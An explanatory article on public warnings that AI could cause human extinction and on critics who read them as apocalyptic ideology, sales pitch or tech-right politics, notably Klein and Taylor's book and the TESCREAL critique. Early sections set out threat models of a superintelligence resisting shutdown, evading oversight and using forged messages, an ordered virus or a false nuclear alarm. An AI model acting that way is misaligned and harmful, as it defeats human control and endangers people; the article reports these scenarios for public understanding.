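# AI extinction warnings, end-times ideology and the tech right: the critique and the replies

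## The warnings, the people who give them and their critics

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. For years such claims circulated mainly among philosophers, programmers and the readers of a few internet forums. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and some of the field's most cited scientists have made them too. Critics answer that the warnings are more ideology than forecast. They make three separate accusations, which are that the warnings borrow their plot from religious apocalypse, that they advertise the product they warn against, and that they suit the politics of Silicon Valley's right wing. The people they accuse disagree with one another about a great deal.

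### How an AI could cause extinction

The warning concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recounts the reasoning as an outsider who never accepted it. An AI that was good enough at designing AI could improve itself, use the improved version to improve itself again, and leave its makers far behind. If its original goals did not include human welfare, it could destroy human life as a side effect of pursuing them. In Bostrom's deliberately absurd example, a stationery company instructs a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and the machine, without any malice, converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the machinery for making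 them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, gives a more detailed version of the warning. It uses a comparison with evolution to argue that AI need not level off at about human ability. The human birth canal could widen only so far before walking upright suffered, which held back the growth of the brain, whereas a developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

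"Goal" has a narrow sense in this argument. In a passage that appears in *The problem with advanced AI* (2025), MIRI calls an AI's behavior goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world to produce a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it wants or feels anything. Whatever the opponent plays, for example, the chess program Stockfish looks for another way to win. MIRI expects any system that can carry out long and difficult projects to show the same persistence across a much wider range of tasks, because without it the projects would fail.

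That would be welcome if the goals were good, but developers do not write a modern AI's goals by hand. They train it on examples and feedback and then watch how it behaves, so it could learn a goal that fits the training but later departs from their intentions. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, claims that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, since humans could not live in most of the worlds it might try to bring about. MIRI considers it a fallacy to infer from "we don't know what it would do" that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one.

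An AI system that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paper clips once it is off. If it plans better than its makers, it would probably succeed. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* lists some of the means it could use: forged messages and phone calls that get people to do its work unknowingly, a new virus ordered from a laboratory, and a false alarm that persuades one nuclear power that another is attacking.

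Critics dispute every step. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent, holds that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. But the paper-clip machine would have a reason to stay on even without that desire, because it can't finish its job while it is off. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises, treats loss of control as possible if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but cautions that experts differ widely on how likely this is.

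Nobody has a scientific way to set the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, so insiders share personal guesses called p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99 per cent or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has said 10 to 20 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The figures are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean that everybody dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society.

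### The statement of May 2023

The best known and shortest of the warnings is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too.

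*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, reported that more than 350 people had signed the statement. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list. It also included the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Several chief executives of AI companies also signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

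The statement was so brief that people with very different views could sign it, so one can infer little from a signature alone about what the signatory expects to happen. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default; he called it "a tent large enough to include me". In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought the statement had to say very little to attract such a list of signatories. Another noted that the security expert Bruce Schneier had signed and then partly withdrawn his support, saying he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction".

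The chief executives' support for the May 2023 extinction warning drew criticism. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology figures had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for six months. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that executives of the major AI companies had not backed that letter. The warning they signed in May was a single sentence that required nothing specific of them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, said in Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that she would believe it wasn't "theater" when the signatories quit their jobs and unplugged the data centers. She likened them to a US president who calls on someone to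 please issue an executive order.

Altman's conduct that month added to the suspicion. He suggested to the Senate that the government license companies to develop AI if they could prove they had the resources to do so safely, and he threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz recalled that Facebook had once asked for regulation and so gained a say in writing the rules. Brian Merchant, another technology writer, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helped Altman's marketing.

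This criticism fits Altman better than it fits the signatories as a whole. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and a professor of pandemics who signed has no AI to sell. The critics were also inferring motives from position and behaviour, which is reasonable but doesn't prove them. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff dismissed the statement as bluffing and then, in an email to the reporter behind Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, conceded that most of the signatories "mean well".

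### Four groups, and the tech right

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes "battles among deeply divided factions" behind the public declarations about AI. At least four groups matter here, and participants in the dispute often conflate them.

Some of the people who warn about AI lead the companies that build it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, has been warning for over a decade. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, collects their remarks. Some of them speak as if they had no control over whether AI gets built. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, was struck by how forcefully Amodei told a documentary maker that this train will not stop and that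 anyone who stands in front of it gets run over. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) refers mainly to this group when it describes people who warn of catastrophe while doing their best to accelerate it.

Safety researchers employed by the companies are a different case. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and has said publicly that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, as Lichtenberg reports. The distinction between employees and management is not always clear. When more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

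Outside campaigners, including PauseAI and MIRI, want AI development stopped by law or treaty. MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Such a proposal would be an odd way to market AI, but Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* groups him with Altman as "AI doomers" and lists Altman under "AI panic marketing".

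The AI safety community consists mostly of employed researchers and outside campaigners. Much of its money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023), critics say longtermism has helped to focus the AI debate on extinction at the expense of problems such as data theft and biased algorithms.

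Accelerationists, who in this debate are people who think companies should develop AI as fast as possible under few or no restraints, reject the warnings. Online, they often shorten "effective accelerationism" to e/acc. One former sympathiser, the commentator Prakash Narayanan, debated the campaigner Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* and put the chance at "literally zero". He argues that the market will keep any one system from taking control of the future, because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data center.

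Other people near this camp accept that AI may replace humanity and don't much object. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, has said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes both men. Sutton and a campaigner for a halt could agree about what might happen and disagree only about whether it would be bad.

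The tech right is a political grouping that cuts across the other four. It consists of technology investors, founders and writers who have allied with the American right, including Peter Thiel, founder of the data company Palantir, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It overlaps most with the accelerationists, but it also includes Musk, who both warns about AI and builds it. Thiel is harder to place because he uses end-times language but casts the opponent of technology as the villain. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, mentions 2025 lectures in which Thiel warned of Armageddon and of a "luddite antichrist". Few salaried safety researchers or outside campaigners belong to the tech right, so a criticism that applies to Thiel may not apply to Hubinger at all.

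### The critics and what they dispute

Political writers interpret the warnings in terms of power. Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's *End Times Fascism* describes a far-right politics that takes collapse for granted and plans for the survival of a chosen few. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reads the insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons. The left is divided, however, and Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is close to the campaigners' position. It leaves the question of extinction open and objects to private companies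 having such power over the future.

AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do, such as through biased decisions or exploited labour. In response to the 2023 statement, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from their practices, a remark that Goudarzi (2023) discussed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Deborah Raji, in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, asked why a problem has to be an "existential risk" to matter. Timnit Gebru, who with the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies they see behind the AI race, compares a model that "goes rogue" to a bridge that falls down. In an interview that yomoyomo quotes, she says people would ask who built such a flimsy bridge, not why it decided to collapse. A campaigner for a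 halt could accept this argument, since a badly built system can still kill people.

Scholars of religion, and essayists with similar interests, study the narrative structure of the warnings. They use "apocalypticism" to mean the belief that the present world will soon end in a catastrophe from which a new order or a saved group emerges. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) begins with the promise that accompanies the threat, that technology will repair a broken world, prolong the body's life and finally free the mind from the body.

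Technology and science journalists have mostly criticized the coverage. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters assume the makers of AI know best, and that enthusiasts and doomers both end up proclaiming the technology's awesome power. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a milder complaint, that those who warn may have reached their conclusions in good faith but people with other intentions are exploiting them.

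A new wave of warnings revived the quarrel in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew more than 100 million views within days. Lennard's and Seymour's articles and Klein and Taylor's book all came out within ten days of his post.

People in this dispute argue over whether the warnings are true, whether they are sincere, and whom they serve. They often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. A chief executive can believe a warning that also attracts investors, and a warning that spreads for poor reasons can still be true. Lichtenberg makes the second point using the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it; such a cascade amplifies true claims as readily as false ones. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*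 (2026) places AI in a long line of predicted technological catastrophes that have not happened, from nuclear war to overpopulation, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern.

Many people cannot assess the technical argument and believe the warning because the makers of AI give it. Evidence that the makers are insincere or self-interested removes that reason for believing it, but does not weaken the argument about goals and capability.

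## Klein and Taylor's argument: end times fascism

Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make the broadest of the political criticisms, and only part of it concerns AI. Klein is a Canadian journalist and professor of climate justice whose earlier books include *No Logo* and *The Shock Doctrine*. Taylor makes documentaries and co-founded the Debt Collective, a union for people in debt. They set out the idea of "end times fascism" in a 2025 essay for the *Guardian* and published the book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*, on 15 September 2026. In it they group the heads of technology companies with Christian Zionists and anti-immigration nationalists, so their claims about AI rest on a larger theory of what these people have in common.

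### From real dangers to private escape

Klein and Taylor's theory begins with dangers they regard as real. In an interview with Alona Ferber of *Prospect*, Klein named three "planetary-scale risks" that the fascists of the 1920s and 1930s could not have imagined: nuclear weapons, climate change and AI.

Klein and Taylor next argue that the powerful know about the danger. In a 2025 interview, Klein told Cerise Castle that billionaires understand the peril perfectly well, and that she is distressed by how readily they take the ending for granted. Taylor made the same point about the Trump administration when talking to Hayes in *Traitors to the Earth*. She thinks its members accept climate change rather than deny it, and speed it up anyway.

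In *The Shock Doctrine*, Klein argued that business interests use the confusion after a disaster to push through policies the public would otherwise resist. Klein and Taylor present end times fascism as going further. Flanders (2025), in *Are We Entering End Times Fascism*, quotes them as saying that right-wing leaders and their rich allies are now "provoking, planning and seeking to profit off apocalypse".

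Finally, the people who profit prepare a way out for themselves. The three groups, which Taylor calls three "bunkers", each have a different one. Religious end-timers, among them Christian Zionists in the United States and messianic Jews in the Israeli government, want to hasten a prophesied war in the Holy Land, after which they believe God will save the faithful. Ethnonationalists treat the nation as the shelter, which is why they present migrants as invaders. Technological end-timers imagine surviving in private bunkers, on Mars or as minds uploaded to a computer. Speaking to The Irish Times, Klein and Taylor jokingly called this hope "the wealth rapture".

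The joke refers to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven as the end approaches. Klein told Democracy Now! in May 2025 that the groups do not have "the same vision" but share an "apocalyptic fever" and a story with the Rapture's structure. She gave Gaza as an example of how people with different beliefs can back the same policy. A believer in the Rapture can welcome the war there as a sign of the Messiah's return, while Trump, she thinks, does not believe this and sees a chance to make money and build a resort.

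In *'They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them'* (Alvarez, 2026), Taylor describes all three groups as united in believing they have a duty to accelerate collapse. The Turkish article *Naomi Klein, yapay zeka balonu için 2008 krizinden daha kötü uyarısında bulundu* reports a BBC World Service interview in which Klein put it more carefully, saying that parts of the coalition actively want things to speed up and giving the religious end-timers as her example. Klein's version is much easier to defend, because a billionaire with a bunker may be frightened or merely indifferent without feeling any duty to hasten collapse.

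### Eco's Armageddon complex

Klein and Taylor take their account of what is old and new in this politics from Umberto Eco, the Italian philosopher and novelist, who was a child under Mussolini. Eco's essay "Ur-Fascism" lists traits that recur in fascist movements. Domani's *Se il fascismo apocalittico è la chiave dei nostri tempi* mentions one of them, the treatment of life as permanent war. Such a war needs a final battle in which "we" defeat "them", and Eco called the expectation of that battle an "Armageddon complex".

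The fascists of Eco's childhood promised their followers a reward on this earth after the battle. Taylor's examples are a house that the Nazis would steal from Jews and give to a supporter, and a farm they would take from Slavs. She and Klein argue that today's fascism still includes the battle but no longer makes that promise. Klein told The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026) that they were looking at a fascism with "no vision of our world continuing".

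Some of their own material is hard to reconcile with that. According to The Progressive, the book opens with "New Gaza", a gleaming city of beautiful buildings and "100 percent full employment". Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner and the envoy Steve Witkoff presented it at Davos in January 2026 with AI-generated pictures. Taylor also speaks of a "cleansed paradise" for the blessed few. Both are promised lands, so Klein and Taylor probably mean that the promise has shrunk to people with the right faith, passport or fortune, and that a good part of what is promised lies somewhere other than Earth. Klein says something close to this on her own page about the book, where she accuses these leaders of being unable to imagine a shared future "even for their ostensible allies".

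Taylor adds the philosopher Günther Anders's point that people could once destroy only particular peoples and cultures, but since the atomic bomb have had to reckon with "omnicide", the killing of everyone. She places the technology executives who discuss the odds of mass extinction in the period since the bomb.

Klein and Taylor coined the term "Armageddon industrial complex", a play on "military-industrial complex". Taylor explained it to Ferber as a loop in which leaders and executives profit from destruction, fuel more of it, and profit again. Data centers are their main AI example. According to Kirkus Reviews (2026), Klein and Taylor write that Silicon Valley abandoned its greener policies while courting Trump and is building huge data centers that burn fossil fuels. A company could take part in this loop whether or not its directors believe the world is ending, so this part of the theory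 is less open to challenge than the claims about what billionaires secretly expect.

### What executives say and do, and what Klein and Taylor infer

Much of Klein and Taylor's evidence about AI is what people say about it. Klein writes that technology oligarchs "tell us they are summoning demons with their machines". The two say that the richest people and the most extreme believers tell stories so alike that "they verge on plagiarism", in a passage of their book reproduced in Head Topics' *Klein and Taylor's End Times Fascism warns far-right and Big Tech threaten*. Both sets of stories have gods and demons, total destruction, and salvation for a chosen few.

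Klein and Taylor sometimes attribute views to tech leaders loosely. Taylor told Alvarez that executives give a 10 or 25 per cent chance that their tools will destroy humanity, but she named nobody. Such estimates do circulate, though some of the best known come from people who don't run companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton. She also told Hayes that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, wants far more energy for AI because the industry is building a "higher consciousness", but she prefaced this with "essentially", so it is her summary of his testimony to Congress. Klein was sarcastically imitating Sam Altman when she said that he "says he's summoning a digital god". Altman's 2015 remark, which Head Topics recounts, fits their theory better than any of these. He said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

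Klein and Taylor treat calling AI a demon and calling it a god as one vocabulary. They may well be right, but the speakers could still want opposite things. Someone who calls AI a demon is usually warning people off it, while someone who calls it a god may be looking forward to its arrival.

The executives' actions are firmer evidence. WVIA's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas*, a review from the American broadcaster NPR, retells the book's account of Colossus, the supercomputer Elon Musk put in Boxtown, a majority-Black, working-class neighbourhood of Memphis, Tennessee. Young people there already had exceptionally high rates of asthma. Klein and Taylor write that within months, nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, had increased by 79 per cent.

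NPR's reviewer takes the 79 per cent figure from the book and does not say who measured it. The review also gives no baseline and leaves it unclear whether the figure describes an average or a peak, which matters because a short peak can rise steeply while the average barely moves. Nor can a percentage alone show how much of the increase came from the data center. The figure is best treated as the book's claim until someone ties it to a particular set of measurements. In any case, it concerns pollution, so it would count against Musk's company whether or not the extinction warnings are true.

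The reviewer also describes an "Apocalypse Ball" held by Peter Thiel's venture-capital firm, which invited guests to "dress for dystopia". One guest came as a doctor of eugenics. The party shows that the guests had an unpleasant sense of humour, but it is poor evidence of what they expect to happen.

Common Dreams reported that, on a 2026 panel with Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, Klein also said the men racing to build superintelligence want "to be free from their workers". She argued that they have been open about wanting a "jobs apocalypse", and that they want it partly because workers organise and push back. Anyone can check whether a company says it wants to automate work, but the claim that it wants to do so to escape unions is Klein's inference about motive. That inference is plausible for some employers but hard to establish for any one of them.

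The central claim, that the powerful have given up on this world, is an inference too. It would explain the bunkers and rockets, but they could also be insurance. A man with a hundred billion dollars who puts the risk of a collapse at 1 per cent can easily afford a shelter. Klein and Taylor themselves report that Musk describes a settlement on Mars as key to the survival of civilisation; they call it a "secular ark", in a passage that Common Dreams quotes. Their best answer is that the people insuring themselves against disaster are also causing it, which is a strong argument where the cause is fossil-fuel use.

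The argument from bunkers has much less force for extinction by AI. Klein told The Irish Times that bunkers were "a bit of a fringe hobby" among the super-rich before Covid, and that the pandemic convinced them it was time to act. A bunker might help against a virus or an angry crowd, but it would do nothing against Bostrom's paper-clip machine, and moving to Mars presumably wouldn't help either. The bunkers are therefore evidence of how billionaires regard pandemics, climate change and the public, but very little evidence of whether the same people believe that superintelligence could kill everyone.

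### Danger without digital gods

Klein lists AI among three planetary risks, and Taylor told The Irish Times that together they form a "backdrop of existential risk". But in the interview with Ferber, Taylor also said that executives are "not building digital gods" but technology that can hack critical infrastructure. She then asked people to think about present dangers, such as the fuel that data centers burn and the theft of knowledge to train AI models.

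Both positions can be right if the danger lies in what AI allows its owners, or anyone else who gets hold of it, to do. Software that shuts down a power grid is dangerous whether or not anyone worships it. A person could greatly fear such software and still think that talk of a digital god flatters the people who sell it.

But the technical argument for extinction doesn't need a god either. If Taylor is right that companies are building tools that can break into critical infrastructure, she has already granted one of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Her remark leaves open whether a superintelligence might use that ability without being told to. The extinction warning depends on that question, and dropping the religious language doesn't answer it.

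Klein and Taylor's own language is sometimes at least as heated as the language they criticise. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's description of AI as a "giant human elimination machine" and notes that they have "AI containment" in view. Taylor told The Intercept that the struggle is one of "life versus the machines". By elimination they seem to mean mainly that machines take people's jobs and use up the resources people live on, but a reader could understandably take it to mean extinction. On the panel, Sanders cited Hinton's fear that AI could escape human control, and Khanna called it "a real risk". Klein spoke about jobs and surveillance, according to Common Dreams.

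She seems to object mainly to resignation. In Zeteo's *The ‘End Times’ Fascists Want Doomsday. Can They Be Stopped?* she says that people are learning to live with a "cloud of apocalypse" over their heads, and that this "is not normal". A campaigner for a halt to AI development could make the same objection.

Their account has a second tension, between AI as an overwhelming force and AI as a financial bubble. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Taylor argues that "circular" debt finances much of the AI economy, and that the frenzied and redundant building could end in a crash like that of 2008. But if AI can replace most workers, a large part of that investment might pay off. Taylor had partly answered this in 2025, when she told Hayes that OpenAI was making a "labor disruption machine" and that it does not always matter whether the machine can do the job. An employer can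 use the threat of it to make workers accept less. This explains how AI could be a bubble and still harm workers, but not how it could be a bubble and a planetary risk, unless the risk comes from systems that already exist.

### Does "fascism" stretch too far?

Scholars have long disagreed about how widely to use the word "fascism". Trilling's essay *Is this fascism?*, which predates the book, describes two approaches. In the first, fascism was a mass movement that grew out of the chaos in Europe after the First World War, with uniformed paramilitaries and a programme of violent national rebirth. In the second, it is a constant presence in unjust societies. The poet Aimé Césaire, for example, saw interwar fascism as the brutality of European empires brought back to Europe.

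Klein and Taylor take the second approach. They point out that the Nazis studied America's racial segregation laws, and that Germany had committed genocide in what is now Namibia decades before Hitler. They define fascism as capitalism's "most ferocious threat response", which turns public anger away from the system and towards the vulnerable. Klein also calls it "capitalism's worst mood". As evidence that fascism has returned, they cite immigration raids, campaigns to strip people of citizenship, hatred of labour unions and the merging of corporate and state power.

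A political scientist might reply that much of this falls short of fascism. Trilling cites Cas Mudde, who distinguishes an extreme right that rejects democracy altogether from a radical right that is hostile to liberal democracy but still contests elections. Historical fascism belongs to the extreme right. Trilling puts Trump, Narendra Modi of India and Giorgia Meloni of Italy in the radical right.

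Klein has two answers. She told Castle that people who check the present against a list of what Mussolini and Hitler did will miss what is new, and the book calls today's fascism a "sequel" and not a "rerun". She told Ferber that anyone who waits until fascism has taken over a whole society has waited too long. The second answer is a good reason to raise the alarm early, but it isn't evidence that the word "fascism" fits. Safety campaigners reason the same way about superintelligence, and their critics make the same complaint.

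Klein's definition of fascism creates a further difficulty. She told Alvarez that fascism surges when capitalism faces both a crisis and a threat from below, which fits Europe after the Russian Revolution well. But she told Castle that the present "counterrevolution" is strange because there never was a revolution. The billionaires were upset about pronouns, diversity programmes and employees who wanted a say at work. In The Irish Times, Taylor traces the story back to the Occupy protests against bankers after the 2008 crash, which were real but did not come close to overthrowing anything. Perhaps an imagined threat is enough. Klein and Taylor both think the super-rich are truly afraid of losing what they have and of ending up in court. But if fear alone is enough, the theory covers many more periods than the ones they have in mind.

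Most of what Klein and Taylor say about AI, including who polluted the air in Memphis, doesn't depend on whether "fascism" is the right word.

### Does a shared story make an alliance?

Technology leaders and Trump have certainly formed a political coalition. Common Dreams describes how technology leaders had prominent seats at his inauguration and wealthy allies, including Musk, took important government positions. Taylor also finds that the coalition shares a hostility to empathy. Musk has called empathy the fatal flaw of Western civilisation, a Christian writer has published a book called *Toxic Empathy*, and Vice President JD Vance has defended an "ordered love" that starts with one's own family and nation.

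It is less clear what holds the coalition together. The publisher's description on NetGalley presents all three groups as "united in their belief" that a cleansing cataclysm is coming, and AI is one form the cataclysm might take. Taylor described the coalition more loosely to The Irish Times. She said that some of these people have religious beliefs, that for others "it's all just about the money", that some are "digital eugenicists" awaiting a superior intelligence, and that others are "just old-fashioned racists". Someone motivated only by money could support Trump for low taxes and light regulation without believing that a cataclysm is coming.

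AI is also the subject the coalition agrees on least. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has feuded with Musk and strongly opposes AI. Klein told Castle that many of Trump's voters hate Silicon Valley, did not vote for AI and do not want to be replaced by it. She and Taylor treat these splits as opportunities for the left, though Klein told The Irish Times she is wary of expecting the coalition to fall apart by itself.

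A more modest claim is still defensible. People who expect to be saved, whether by God, a border or their wealth, have less reason to worry about what happens to everyone else. The shared story could make it easier for very different partners to tolerate the damage their alliance does, even if it did not bring them together. Thiel, a technology investor who lectures on the Antichrist, is the clearest example of someone who belongs to two of the groups, but one unusual case doesn't establish how the rest are connected.

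### Owners and researchers

The Intercept's interview opened with a clip of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, confirming that he believes AI could kill everyone in less than a decade. But Coxon doesn't resemble the people in Klein and Taylor's theory. According to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he had spent three years training advanced models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he left accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him. Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise AI systems, said that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed.

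Nothing Klein and Taylor report about islands, rockets and private shelters applies to these three. More importantly, the theory of end times fascism requires a group that expects to survive the catastrophe, but in the plainest form of the extinction warning, nobody survives, including Anthropic's employees. The theory better fits the people Taylor describes as "exalting" in the possibility that a digital being might take over, most of whom are not issuing warnings.

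Taylor's argument about ownership does apply to employed researchers. In her conversation with Hayes, she says critics must always ask who owns the machines and the code, and whose agenda they serve. On this view, a worried employee's sincerity hardly matters, because the employee doesn't decide what the company builds. Marks comes close to conceding this when he says people in the industry keep going because of competitive pressure. Ownership is a good explanation of why the warnings have not stopped the work.

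The reviewers for NPR, The Progressive and Kirkus don't ask whether Klein and Taylor's theory about billionaires also covers the scientists those billionaires employ. NPR's reviewer calls the book "brilliant", The Progressive's is nearly as enthusiastic, and Kirkus gave it a starred review whose one reservation is that the remedies are "smart but familiar".

### "Hereness"

Klein and Taylor's alternative to escape is a politics they call "hereness". They take it from the Jewish Labour Bund, a socialist movement powerful in Eastern Europe before the Second World War. The Bund faced violent antisemitism but rejected the Zionist view that safety lay in Palestine. It held that Jews had a right to stay where they lived and improve those places alongside other workers. Klein sees the same impulse in local campaigns against data centers and in an uprising in Albania to protect a nature reserve from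 developers. *The Rise of End Times Fascism* (The Fire These Times, 2025) describes the aim as helping people "fall in love with the world again".

Klein and Taylor want this movement to be broad. One model is the opposition to immigration raids in Minnesota, where anarchists, churchgoers, Indigenous people, immigrants and former Republican voters worked together. The journalist Adam Serwer called it "neighbourism", and Klein and Taylor have adopted the word. Taylor told The Irish Times that she wants a "politics of impurity", which finds points of connection between people who disagree. She had already suggested to Hayes that dislike of AI on the right could support an alliance "against the machines".

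Their proposals include moratoriums on data centers, strict regulation of technology companies, higher taxes on billionaires, a cap on wealth, and nuclear disarmament. They reject the objection that such taxes would stifle innovation, and point out that the high tax rates of the Second World War era paid for the public research behind transistors, microchips and the early internet. If the AI boom ends in a crash, Taylor wants the public to respond as it did in the 1930s and demand a rebuilding of public services.

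Someone who fears extinction could support part of this programme for different reasons. A moratorium on data centers would limit the computing power available for training larger AI systems, which campaigners for a halt also want. They and Klein would still disagree about how long the moratorium should last. Clean energy, local consent and public ownership might satisfy many of Klein's objections to a data center, but they would not make a superintelligence trained there any easier to control.

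## The argument from ancestry: eugenics, transhumanism and longtermism

Klein and Taylor connect technology leaders to the religious right through a story that both groups tell. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the same leaders' ideas to the eugenics movement of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024, they argue that so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because seven related ideologies, all with roots in eugenics, made it look like the obvious next step for humanity. AGI is roughly a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can. They say the same ideologies produced both the hope of an AI paradise and the fear of an AI apocalypse.

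Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and founded the research institute DAIR. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Torres, she says she had expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find "a direct link". Torres started out as a critic, then spent years inside the longtermist movement before turning against it. They told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the second paper they ever published was a critique of transhumanism.

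### Seven movements and one acronym

The acronym began as a labour-saving device. Gebru and Torres kept having to explain that the person they were discussing belonged to several movements at once, so they strung the initials together in roughly the order in which the movements appeared. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper for general readers, describes the seven in much these terms:

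- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds, live far longer and eventually become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988 around the Extropy Institute, that wanted intelligence, order and lifespan to grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism:** self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history, the "Singularity", after which change becomes too fast for people to understand.
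- **Cosmism (the modern kind):** humans should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- **Rationalism:** a community that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning and has long treated AI as one of the world's most important problems.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement for doing the most good, which began with global poverty and relies heavily on calculation.
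- **Longtermism:** the concern for the far future that many effective altruists share. In its stronger version, the far future outweighs nearly everything else.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating these movements as one bundle. The movements share an ancestry in eugenics and many members. They expect both a utopia and a possible apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes are common in them, and their billionaire supporters give them great influence over the technology industry.

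The overlap in membership is easy to confirm for the best-known figures. Bostrom was an Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres compares the bundle of ideologies to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders between them, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

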